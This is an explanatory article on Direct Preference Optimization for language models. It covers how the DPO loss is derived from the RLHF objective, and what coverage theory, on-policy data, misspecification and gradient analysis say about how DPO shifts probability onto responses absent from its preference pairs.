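# How the preference data used in DPO affects a model's behaviour outside that data

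## DPO, preference pairs and two kinds of unfamiliar input

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is a way of training a language model on comparisons. Each comparison, called a preference pair, has a prompt and two responses, one marked better (chosen) and one marked worse (rejected). Training raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed the method in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers had used to turn raw language models into assistants such as ChatGPT. In *Lecture 6* of a course on post-training, Nathan Lambert lists Olmo 3, SmolLM 3 and Nemotron 3, all from 2025, among the models still trained partly with DPO or a close variant, though he thinks most labs can now get higher peak performance by other means.

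The preference pairs cover very little of what a model can produce. Llama 3, an open model from Meta, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens (words and pieces of words), which allows roughly 10<sup>51</sup> different ten-token responses. A preference dataset holds two responses per prompt, or perhaps a few more. DPO's effect on all the others depends on how training generalizes, and the evidence on that is much less settled than the algebra behind the method.

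### Imitation, reward models and reinforcement learning

A language model generates text one token at a time, and multiplying the token probabilities gives the probability of a whole response. The model is therefore a policy $\pi(y \mid x)$, which assigns a probability to every response $y$ to a prompt $x$.

Developers first train the model to predict the next token over a large body of text. They then usually apply supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate example responses. A frozen copy of the resulting model is the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the baseline for measuring every later change in probability.

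Preference data pair each good answer with a worse one, whereas SFT needs only the good answers. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who asks how to reply to a professor's email about a late assignment. The chosen response suggests apologising politely and proposing a new date. The rejected one tells the student to say they were busy and let the professor deal with it.

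RLHF uses such pairs in two stages. Developers first train a reward model, a separate network that gives each response a score $r(x,y)$. To connect scores with judgements they assume the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response about a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 about 95%. Only the gap matters, so adding the same number to every score for a prompt doesn't change the predicted judgements.

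In the second stage the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Left alone, this would push the policy towards odd text on which the reward model happens to be wrong. The objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

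The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, weighted by $\beta$. The divergence is zero when the policy and the reference model assign the same probabilities to responses, and it grows as the policy puts more probability on responses that the reference model rarely gives.

For a long time, the usual algorithm for this stage was Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which caps the size of each update. PPO also needs an additional "critic" network to estimate the expected reward, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) points out. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a later algorithm, drops the critic and compares each response's score with the average for a group of responses sampled for the same prompt.

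### Deriving the DPO loss

DPO starts from the same objective and solves it on paper. Let $w(y) = e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ be a response's reference probability multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. Writing out the KL term and dividing by $-\beta$ then turns the maximization into a minimization of

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log\pi(y \mid x) - \log w(y)\big]$$

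This is almost a KL divergence between the policy and $w$. The one obstacle is that $w$ does not sum to 1 over all responses. Dividing it by its own sum, $Z(x)$, repairs that at the cost of a term that does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is smallest when its two distributions are equal, so the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

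The policy is the reference model with every response reweighted by its reward. A large $\beta$ keeps the policy near the reference model by weakening the effect of reward. One extra point of reward multiplies a response's relative odds by about 2.7 when $\beta$ is 1 and by about 22,000 when $\beta$ is 0.1.

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$, which is a sum over every possible response. But the formula also runs backwards, from policy to reward:

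$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the $Z(x)$ terms cancel. Rafailov and colleagues then put the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$ and choose its parameters to make the recorded judgements as likely as possible. What remains of the reward is the implicit reward, $\beta$ times the log of a response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model:

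$$\hat r(y) = \beta\,\big(\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

The policy thus doubles as a reward model. For a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$ the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\hat r(y_c) - \hat r(y_r)\big)$$

averaged over the dataset.

For example, suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and the reference model gives the polite reply to the professor a log-probability of −40 and the rude one −38. Before training, the policy equals the reference model, so both implicit rewards are 0 and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, or 0.693. If the log-probabilities after some training are −39 and −42, the implicit rewards are 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 for the polite reply and 0.1 × (−4) = −0.4 for the rude one. The margin is now 0.5, $\sigma(0.5)$ is 0.622, and the loss has fallen to 0.474.

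If training had instead led to −43 and −46, the implicit rewards would be −0.3 and −0.8. The margin would again be 0.5 and the loss 0.474, but the polite reply would be about twenty times less likely than before training. Lambert flags this as a subtle risk of the method, because the loss depends only on the margin. Probabilities over all responses sum to 1, so the probability lost by the two replies would have gone to other responses.

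The derivation doesn't show which ones. The formula for $\pi^*$ determines the probability of every response, but the loss is computed only on the responses in the data. Mathematical work on coverage (how far the data include the inputs the model may receive and the responses it may produce) tries to characterize this gap.

### Three distributions in one dataset

Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health*, write the process that generates a preference pair as a product. With $c$ recording which response won, it amounts to

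$$P(x, y_1, y_2, c) = \mu(x)\;\pi(y_1 \mid x)\,\pi(y_2 \mid x)\;p(c \mid x, y_1, y_2)$$

Here $\mu$ is the distribution of prompts, $\pi$ the distribution of responses and $p$ the distribution of judgements. Any of them can differ between training and use.

*UltraFeedback* (2023) is a public dataset of 63,967 instructions, each with about four model-generated completions scored by OpenAI's GPT-4. Suppose a developer applies DPO to a new model with pairs from this dataset and then sells it to hospitals. Nurses ask terse questions about handover notes and drug interactions, and the dataset's instructions may include almost nothing similar. The completions all came from older models, whose phrasing and typical mistakes differ from the new model's, so no pair marks the new model's own mistakes as bad. The scores reflect GPT-4's judgement of a good answer, but a nurse in the middle of a shift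 may want two lines where GPT-4 gave high scores to six paragraphs. The developer could fix any of these problems without fixing the others, for instance by collecting real questions from nurses but still using GPT-4 to score the answers.

Kim and colleagues think the judgements are the main concern, because people judge subjectively, contradict themselves and change their minds from one day to the next, and more data does not fix that, whereas the developer controls where prompts and responses come from. This is reasonable when the developer samples the responses from the reference model, which is the case they have in mind, but much less so for a downloaded dataset. The single $\pi$ in the formula is also an idealization, because the two responses in a pair can come from different models. According to Lambert, Olmo 3's developers used an approach that can pair chosen responses from a 32-billion-parameter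 Qwen3 model with rejected ones from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

### Two meanings of "out of distribution"

An input is "out of distribution" when it is unlike the training data. In work on DPO, the phrase has two meanings, and papers often use it without specifying which.

One kind of unfamiliar input is a prompt from a domain, language or style that the preference data do not contain. For example, Rafailov and colleagues trained models to summarize Reddit posts and then gave them news articles, which they called out of distribution.

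The other concerns responses. *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applies the phrase to a reward model that scores text from a policy other than the one that produced its training pairs, even if the prompts are identical. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) likewise uses it for problems caused by training only on other models' responses. The relevant case here is an unseen response, which appears in none of the training pairs although its prompt does. Examples include a third reply to the student with the late assignment, a reply in Finnish, or gibberish.

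A method that helps with unfamiliar responses may not help with unfamiliar prompts, and vice versa. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses separate distributions for prompts and responses in its notation. Its online and offline methods draw prompts from the same fixed dataset and differ only in where the responses come from. An experiment of this design can show the effect of fresh responses, but not how a model trained on forum posts handles a legal contract.

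Many ordinary tests fit neither meaning well. A Reddit post held back from training is a new prompt, but it is similar to the posts used in training, so good results on such posts are weak evidence about either problem.

### On-policy data as a matter of degree

Preference pairs are on-policy when their responses come from the model being trained, and off-policy when they come from other models, people or an existing dataset. Guo and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which a pair is on-policy only if the policy at the current training step generated both responses. This excludes pairs with one response from another model, and pairs sampled from the starting model once the first update has changed the policy.

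Two shifts can separate the preference data from the policy. The first is present from the start if another model generated the pairs. The second builds up as training moves the policy away from where it began. The original DPO recipe addresses only the first. Rafailov and colleagues prefer pairs sampled from the reference model, and when only pairs from another source are available, they first fine-tune the model on the chosen responses to bring it closer to the data.

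Other papers define "on-policy" more loosely. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) counts pairs from "a recent checkpoint" as on-policy, and describes generating a batch of them before training and mixing it with off-policy datasets. *P$^2$-DPO* (2026) goes further and calls a response on-policy if the reference model gives it more than some small probability, whoever wrote it. This is useful because a human-written answer can be just what the model would produce. But the definition is hard to apply to long responses, which have tiny probabilities even under the model that generated them. The polite reply in the worked example had a log-probability of −40, or a probability of about 4 in 10<sup>18</sup>.

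The distinction between offline and on-policy data makes more sense as a scale. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) measure it by $s$, the number of training updates between refreshes of the model that generates the responses. Ordinary offline DPO never refreshes that model, so $s$ is infinite. At $s = 1$, every update uses responses from the latest model, and their "semi-online" settings of 5, 10 and 100 lie in between. In *BPO*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2024) instead count the rounds of labelling, from a single round before training up to one at every step. Even PPO, the textbook on-policy method, is not quite fully on-policy. In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) explain that PPO can make several updates on one batch of responses, so the later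 updates use responses from a slightly outdated model.

Two named procedures recur:

- Iterative DPO runs in rounds. The latest model generates new responses, a person or a model labels them, and training passes over the whole new set before the next round. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) calls such methods only partially online, since the data age within a round and may include off-policy pairs as well.
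- Online DPO does this at every step: sample a prompt, sample two responses from the current policy, have a labeller pick one, update, repeat.

Researchers also differ in whether they update the reference model. Some keep the original throughout. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* resets the reference to the current policy at the start of each round, and Xu and colleagues argue that the reference should always be the model that generated the latest responses. If the reference is updated, the implicit reward measures only the change since the last update, and $\beta$ no longer directly limits the total distance from the original model.

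### Two claims about behaviour outside the data

The first claim is that DPO moves probability onto responses absent from its data, an effect called dispersion. The worked example shows that the loss permits this. The loss function alone does not determine whether trained models do this, how strongly, or whether the probability moves to good or bad responses.

The second claim is that a model generalizes better when trained on pairs it wrote itself than on pairs from elsewhere. Tang and colleagues and Tajwar and colleagues both argue for on-policy sampling, while *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* questions whether the advantage always holds. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) gives the usual reasoning, which is that the model trains on text from one distribution but in deployment has to continue from its own text.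 This reasoning is about unseen responses and offers little evidence about unfamiliar prompts, although "generalizes better" suggests both.

The claim is also hard to test, because switching to on-policy data tends to change the judge as well. People cannot label new pairs at every training step, so a language model or a reward model does it. Guo and colleagues, for example, compared online DPO using labels from a large language model with offline DPO using labels that people had given in advance. A difference between two such models could come from the responses, the judgements or both. Using a reward model as the judge complicates the comparison further, because its own training pairs are usually off-policy.

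## Coverage theory: what the comparisons leave undetermined

The DPO loss depends only on the margin between the two implicit rewards, which regroups into

$$\hat r(y_c) - \hat r(y_r) = \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

The second term never changes, so training can lower the loss only by raising the ratio between the policy's probabilities for the chosen and rejected responses.

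Suppose a model has only three possible replies to the student with the late assignment: the polite one, the rude one, and a third that appears in no preference pair. The data contain only comparisons in which the polite reply beats the rude one, and $\beta$ is 0.1.

| | Polite (chosen) | Rude (rejected) | Unseen | DPO loss | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.693 | 0 |
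| Policy A | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.589 | 0.29 |
| Policy B | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.589 | 1.18 |

Both policies make the polite reply nine times as likely as the rude one, so both have a margin of 0.1 × log 9, or about 0.22, and a loss of 0.589. But policy A gives the polite reply 72% of the time, while policy B nearly always gives a reply that nobody has judged. More judgements of the same pair would not distinguish the two policies. If 55.5% of judges preferred the polite reply, a ratio of nine would minimise the average loss, and both policies would be optimal.

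The KL penalty in the RLHF objective does distinguish A and B. The penalty is about 0.09 larger for B (0.1 times the difference in KL), so B scores higher on the objective only if its replies get enough extra reward to offset this. The unseen reply can still become more likely under the penalty. Of all the policies with a ratio of nine, the one closest to the reference model gives that reply a probability of about 0.27, slightly higher than its starting probability.

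### PPO's solutions as a subset of DPO's

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) formalizes this freedom by comparing two sets of policies. The DPO set contains every policy that minimizes the DPO loss on a dataset. The PPO set contains every policy that results from fitting a reward model to the same dataset and then maximizing the KL-penalized reward exactly, which is what PPO tries to do. The paper proves that the PPO set is a proper subset of the DPO set, so DPO can reach every policy that PPO can, and some others.

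Every PPO solution also minimizes the DPO loss. A PPO solution is the reference model reweighted by a fitted reward, so its implicit reward equals that reward up to a constant for each prompt, and it fits the preference pairs just as well. DPO can therefore reach any PPO solution that exploits a mistake in the reward model.

An example with three responses shows that DPO can produce policies that PPO cannot. The reference model gives the responses probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the data contain one pair, in which the first response is preferred to the second. DPO's loss is smallest when the second response has probability zero, however the remaining probability is split between the other two. DPO may therefore return (0.1, 0, 0.9), which puts most of the probability on a response that had none under the reference model. PPO cannot return this policy because it reweights the reference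 probabilities, which leaves a probability of zero at zero.

The example depends on the reference model giving a response zero probability. No real reference model does this, because a language model computes token probabilities with a softmax, which makes them all positive. The example also needs a judge who never errs, because the loss pushes the rejected response's probability all the way to zero only if the judge is never wrong.

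Their simulation, which avoids the zero, has 8 prompts and 8 responses, small neural networks as the policy and the reward model, and a random set of pairs that covers only some of the responses to each prompt. DPO raised the probability of one uncovered response from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated some uncovered responses, but PPO kept their probabilities low because its KL penalty applied to them too. The rise to 0.23 is an example picked from a tiny system and doesn't indicate how often such increases happen. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) shows that the optima of the DPO loss can include policies that give almost no probability to any chosen response in the training set.

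### Global and partial coverage

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, asked how good the data must be for each method to succeed. They treat a whole response as a single action and assume that the reference model generated the pairs. Global coverage then means that no policy can make any response more than $C_{\text{glo}}$ times as likely as the reference model does:

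$$\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C_{\text{glo}} \quad \text{for every policy } \pi$$

Partial coverage, which they call local KL-ball coverage, requires this only of policies whose average KL divergence from the reference model is at most $\varepsilon$, and its constant is $C_\varepsilon$. In the three-reply example, $C_{\text{glo}}$ is 5 because a policy could raise the probability of the unseen reply from 0.2 to 1. Among policies no further from the reference model than policy A, the largest possible increase is about 2.7-fold.

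They proved that DPO needs global coverage. Their proof again uses three responses, the third of which the reference model never produces, but it allows for fallible judges and assumes that DPO has learned the first two rewards almost perfectly. If both implicit rewards are too low by 0.01 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the first two responses each have $e^{-0.1}$ times their ideal probability, and the missing 9.5% goes to the third. The KL divergence becomes infinite and the policy's value under the RLHF objective falls to minus infinity. The DPO loss is unchanged, because an equal error in both rewards cancels out of the margin. They proved a similar result for Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), a variant of DPO with a different loss, and conjectured that it extends to other offline methods that contrast two responses.

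For online RLHF, partial coverage suffices if the learned rewards are bounded, say between $-R$ and $R$. The best policy must score at least as well on the penalized objective as the reference model, whose penalty is zero. Its reward can exceed the reference model's by at most $2R$, so its penalty is at most $2R$ and its KL divergence from the reference model is at most $2R/\beta$. The data therefore need not cover policies further away. If $\varepsilon_r$ is the average squared error of the learned reward on responses from the reference model, the policy's shortfall from the optimum is at most of order $C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon_r}$ for DPO and $C_\varepsilon\sqrt{\varepsilon_r}$ for RLHF.

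This argument depends largely on rewards being bounded. Song and colleagues concede that RLHF would fail in the same way if the reward model gave the third response an infinite score. They consider that unrealistic because developers routinely clip or normalize rewards, whereas no comparable step limits DPO's implicit reward.

DPO's failure is also only a possibility. The proof shows that a bad policy is compatible with accurate rewards on the covered responses, but *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) objects that DPO might never output that policy.

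### Can global coverage hold for language?

Formally, a finite $C_{\text{glo}}$ always exists, because every token has a positive probability and responses have a maximum length. But $C_{\text{glo}}$ is enormous. There are 10<sup>51</sup> possible ten-token responses, so the reference model must give at least one of them a probability of 10<sup>−51</sup> or less. A policy that always gave that response would make it at least 10<sup>51</sup> times as likely as the reference model does, and a bound that multiplies the reward error by that factor gives no useful guarantee.

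Partial coverage is less of an improvement than it sounds. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the limit on the KL divergence is 20. A policy within that limit could give probability one half to a reply whose reference log-probability is −40, multiplying its probability by about 10<sup>17</sup>. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the constant can grow exponentially, and they also assume it is reasonably small. The theorems therefore give a reason to expect RLHF to be safer than DPO, but they don't provide a usable estimate of how either will behave on a real language model.

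Coverage by the reference model is also a weaker property than presence in the dataset. A reply that the model gives once in a thousand attempts is well covered in the theorem's sense, but a dataset with two responses per prompt will almost certainly not contain it.

### Adding the missing penalty

Song and colleagues' remedy, Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), keeps the DPO loss on the recorded pairs and adds a KL penalty estimated on fresh responses from the current policy. These responses need no preference labels. In the three-reply example, the penalty would favour A over B without using any information about whether the third reply is good.

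The tests of HyPO used summaries of Reddit posts and Pythia, a family of small open models. With the 2.8-billion-parameter model, GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to a reference summary 50.5% of the time for HyPO and 44.4% for DPO, and the KL divergence was 49 for HyPO and 69 for DPO. The 1.4-billion-parameter model showed a similar pattern. Training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback with DPO lowered its average score on the chat benchmark MT-Bench from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO lowered it only to 8.09.

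So the unrestrained drift that the theory describes does seem to do some harm in practice. But HyPO still had a lower win rate than PPO on the summaries, and Song and colleagues suggest that reward models may generalize better.

### When unseen responses deserve more probability

A developer may want a policy to shift towards unseen responses. If both responses in a pair are mediocre, a good policy should give both less often and something better more often. Song and colleagues give an example with three responses, whose two features have the values (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1). The reward is a weighted sum of the features, and the data contain only comparisons between the first two responses.

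The printed weights, 10 and 1, appear to be swapped, because they make the unseen third response the worst of the three. With weights of 1 and 10, the example works. The rewards are then 1, 5.5 and 10, so the second response usually beats the first, and the learner can infer that the second feature, which the third response has more of, is valuable. If the three responses start with equal probabilities and $\beta$ is 1, the best policy gives the third a probability of 98.9% and lowers the probability of both responses in the data.

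A larger simulation had 100 responses with 16 features each and 10,000 pairs drawn from the first 50 responses. Both DPO and online reinforcement learning made the chosen responses less likely on average and raised the probability of the best response, which was not in the data. In a second simulation the responses shared no features, so training on one gave no information about the others. DPO again moved probability onto the unseen responses, but it could not favour the good ones.

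In the feature setting, coverage requires the data to span the features rather than the responses. This is easier to achieve, since 50 responses can easily span 16 features. It is the best theoretical reason for hoping that a few thousand pairs can improve behaviour on responses they do not contain, but it relies on the reward being a simple function of features that the model represents. This is true by assumption in the simulations, but nobody knows how nearly it is true of helpfulness or honesty in a language model.

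### Equivalence when the reward model and the policy match

The following year, *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proved that online and offline methods have the same set of optimal policies whatever the coverage of the data. This looks like the opposite of the earlier conclusion, although three of the researchers worked on both papers.

RLHF and DPO find the same policies under three assumptions. The main one is that the reward model and the policy can express the same reward functions. The other two are that optimization is exact and that the policy is flexible enough to contain the best solutions to the DPO loss. The first stage of RLHF and the whole of DPO then search the same functions for the best fit to the same judgements, so they find the same ones. The second stage of RLHF converts each reward function into its optimal policy, which is the policy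 DPO had already found.

In the three-reply example, the data require a reward model to score the polite reply 0.22 above the rude one. If the reward model scores the unseen reply 0.06 below the polite one, RLHF ends at policy A. If it scores the unseen reply 0.30 above the polite one, RLHF ends at policy B. Both reward models fit the pair equally well. RLHF's KL penalty applies to every response, but it cannot correct a reward that the data don't determine.

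The two results differ because they make different assumptions about the learned rewards. Song and colleagues bound the reward model's scores but leave DPO's implicit reward unbounded, which gives RLHF a smaller set of functions to choose from. Swamy and colleagues give both methods the same set. Song and colleagues' own analysis is consistent with this explanation, since it shows that DPO also needs only partial coverage if every policy beyond the KL limit is discarded in advance. The equivalence does not cover Xu, Fu and colleagues' counterexample because the proof takes the log of each reference probability and so requires all of them to be nonzero.

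The equivalence between DPO and RLHF can also fail for other reasons. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) identifies a condition on RLHF's optimal policy. It shows that when this condition fails, a small change to that policy widens the margin on the recorded pairs and lowers the DPO loss, so RLHF's optimal policy does not minimise the DPO loss.

### Why online training still wins in practice

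If the methods are equivalent in theory, any difference between them in practice needs explaining. Swamy and colleagues ran offline and online DPO on the Reddit summaries with the same starting model, loss and settings. For the online version, they trained a reward model on the same human judgements, used it to score 25 summaries per post sampled from the starting policy, and took the highest- and lowest-scoring ones as a new pair. They did not resample during training, so this amounts to a single round of iterative DPO.

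In the fuller results of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, GPT-4o rated the 1.4-billion-parameter model's summaries better than human-written ones 49.7% of the time after offline DPO and 56.1% after online DPO. The figure was 52.2% after a second pass over the offline pairs, and 59.3% after online training that started from the offline DPO model. None of this training used new human judgements, so the online pairs could only pass on what the reward model had already learned from the offline pairs.

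Swamy and colleagues accept that poor coverage contributes to the gap but doubt that it explains all of it. Adding a KL penalty to DPO narrows the gap without closing it, and SimPO, a variant of DPO with no reference model, does well on several benchmarks. They also point out that their online and offline runs used the same regularizer. This last argument is weaker than it looks, because DPO's regularization acts only on the responses in its pairs. The online pairs came from the policy, so the same formula restrained the two models on different responses.

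To explain why training a reward model first can work better than offline DPO, "All Roads Lead to Likelihood" favours the hypothesis that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples, so a reward model can find a simple rule that accounts for the judgements. The second stage then searches only among policies that are optimal for simple rules, whereas offline DPO has to learn the more complicated policy directly. On this account, many policies fit the preference pairs, and the reward model's tendency to learn simple rules helps to choose among them.

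If this account is right, the gap should vanish when judging is as hard as writing. Two experiments tested this. In the first, summaries were only two words long, and online training raised the win rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%. The second replaced the judge with ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with a hidden reference summary, so that an accurate judge would need to know the reference text. Offline DPO scored 0.354 and online DPO 0.352.

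The two-word test doesn't separate their explanation from coverage, because there are far fewer possible two-word responses, so a dataset covers them much better. The ROUGE-L test separates the two better, because its summaries were of normal length and its offline pairs came from the starting model. In another experiment with pairs from the starting model, but with GPT-4o as the judge, a round of online training after offline DPO still raised the win rate from 56.8% to 65.2%. But these results all come from one task and one family of small models.

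These results concern learning from a fixed set of human judgements. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* proves that when new judgements can be collected during training, on-policy DPO can need far fewer comparisons than any offline learner restricted to samples from the starting model.

### How often each pair appears

The problems described so far come from responses missing from the data. Gopalan and colleagues showed that DPO can also go wrong when every response is well covered, there are unlimited judgements that follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, and the optimization is perfect.

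A language model has far fewer parameters than there are combinations of prompts and responses, so it can't adjust every probability independently. The true reward will usually not match any implicit reward that the model can express. In statistics, such a model is misspecified. DPO then settles for the closest match, where "closest" depends on the data:

$$\hat r_{\text{DPO}} = \arg\min_{r}\sum_{x,y,y'} n_{x,y,y'}\; d_{\text{KL}}\big(p^*(y \text{ beats } y')\,\|\,p_r(y \text{ beats } y')\big)$$

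The minimum is over the rewards the policy can express, $p^*$ and $p_r$ are the preference probabilities under the true reward and under $r$, and $n$ is the number of times the dataset compares that pair. Pairs that are compared more often get more weight, and missing coverage is the extreme case of unequal weights, in which a pair gets none.

Their example has three responses with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter $\theta$ and assigns the responses probabilities proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. All three probabilities start at one third. Raising the probability of the first response necessarily lowers that of the second, which has the highest reward.

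If nearly all comparisons are between the first response and the third, the first usually wins and DPO increases $\theta$. With $\beta$ at 1, the probabilities become about 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24, and the average reward falls from 2 to 1.85. If nearly all comparisons are between the first and second, DPO lowers $\theta$, the probability of the best response rises to 0.51, and the average reward rises to 2.20. Every judgement in both datasets follows the same true preferences, so the developer's choice of which responses to compare determines whether training helps or does harm.

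The example is consistent with Song and colleagues' theorem, although Gopalan and colleagues conclude, contrary to the theorem, that global coverage is not sufficient. The theorem bounds the shortfall by coverage multiplied by reward error. In the example $C_{\text{glo}}$ is only 3, but the reward error is large because the policy is too inflexible to express the true reward, so the theorem allows a large shortfall. RLHF avoids this problem only if its reward model is more flexible than the policy. A reward model with the same single parameter would lead to the same error, as the equivalence result implies.

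A one-parameter policy is far simpler than a network with billions of parameters, so how severe misspecification is in real models remains an empirical question. Gopalan and colleagues propose a fix, AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable term to the implicit reward of each training response. These terms can account for the part of the true reward that the policy cannot express, and a penalty restricts them to changes that would not alter the RLHF solution.

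Llama 3.1 8B scored 25.4% on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, before training on UltraFeedback. It scored 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. In law and history, accuracy fell below the starting model's with DPO but rose above it with AuxDPO. The gain from AuxDPO is large, but its cause is uncertain, because the extra terms AuxDPO adds for individual responses could also compensate for mistaken labels.

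### Accuracy on pairs and quality of output

He, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Ultra-DPO*, restated the coverage gap as a difference between two sums. They showed that DPO can be read as optimizing

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)}\Big[\sum_{y\in\{y_c,\,y_r\}}\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big(r(x,y)-\hat r(y)\big)\Big]$$

where $\hat r$ is the implicit reward.

The RLHF objective has the same terms, but sums them over every response the policy can produce, using a reward model's estimates where DPO uses human judgements of two responses. This reinterprets the ratio argument more than it identifies a new limit on DPO, but it suggests checking whether a model keeps improving on pairs like those in its data while its own output gets worse.

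The experiments used Qwen2.5-7B and HH-RLHF, a dataset of human judgements about helpful and harmless dialogue. As DPO moved the policy further from the reference model, its accuracy on held-out pairs kept rising, but its win rate against the reference model peaked and then fell. With GRPO and a learned reward model, reward and win rate rose together throughout the range tested. Close to the reference model, however, DPO had a higher win rate than GRPO at the same KL divergence. Its direct use of human judgements seems to help until the policy has moved too far from the data.

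Their method, also called Ultra-DPO, combines the ordinary DPO loss with a second term computed on fresh responses from the policy, using DPO's implicit reward as the score. GPT-5.2 preferred its responses to those of the SFT model 87.8% of the time on HH-RLHF, compared with 84.3% for DPO. For models trained on UltraFeedback and tested on the AlpacaEval 2.0 instructions, the figures were 78.4% for their method and 69.1% for DPO.

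The results for Ultra-DPO and HyPO are hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the coverage argument. Ultra-DPO works best when the weight on the implicit reward exceeds the weight on the KL penalty, and the gradient of the second term then pushes the policy away from the reference model. HyPO's extra term has the opposite sign, yet HyPO also beat DPO. The two experiments used different models and data, and DPO may have moved the policy too far from the reference model in HyPO's experiment and not far enough in Ultra-DPO's. But when He and colleagues reduced Ultra-DPO's KL weight almost to zero, the divergence rose sharply and the win rate dropped.

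## Gradient analysis: how training moves probability to unseen responses

Many policies fit the same preference pairs equally well, and training reaches only one of them through gradient descent, which changes the model's parameters in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Several researchers have therefore tried to work out how one step changes the probabilities of the chosen response, the rejected response and all other responses.

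### The 3D-properties argument

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025) argue in *3D-Properties* that the dispersion of probability onto unseen responses follows from the form of the DPO loss. Dispersion is one of the three Ds in the title. The other two are a drastic drop in the rejected response's probability and the degradation of training into only suppressing rejected responses.

Let $\pi_c$ and $\pi_r$ be the policy's probabilities for the chosen and rejected responses. The slope of the loss with respect to each is

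$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \pi_c} = -\frac{k}{\pi_c}, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \pi_r} = \frac{k}{\pi_r}, \qquad k = \beta\,\sigma\big(\hat r(y_r) - \hat r(y_c)\big)$$

Both slopes contain the same factor $k$, which shrinks as the policy separates the pair better. This factor cancels in the ratio of the rejected slope to the chosen slope, leaving $-\pi_c/\pi_r$. If the chosen response has a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.004, the loss is 100 times as sensitive to the rejected probability as to the chosen one.

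The imbalance has no upper limit. With $\alpha$ standing for the ratio of the two reference probabilities raised to the power $\beta$, and $\beta$ below 1, the slopes behave as follows when $\pi_r$ approaches zero:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \pi_c} \approx -\alpha\beta\,\pi_c^{-\beta-1}\,\pi_r^{\beta} \to 0, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \pi_r} \approx \alpha\beta\,\pi_c^{-\beta}\,\pi_r^{\beta-1} \to \infty$$

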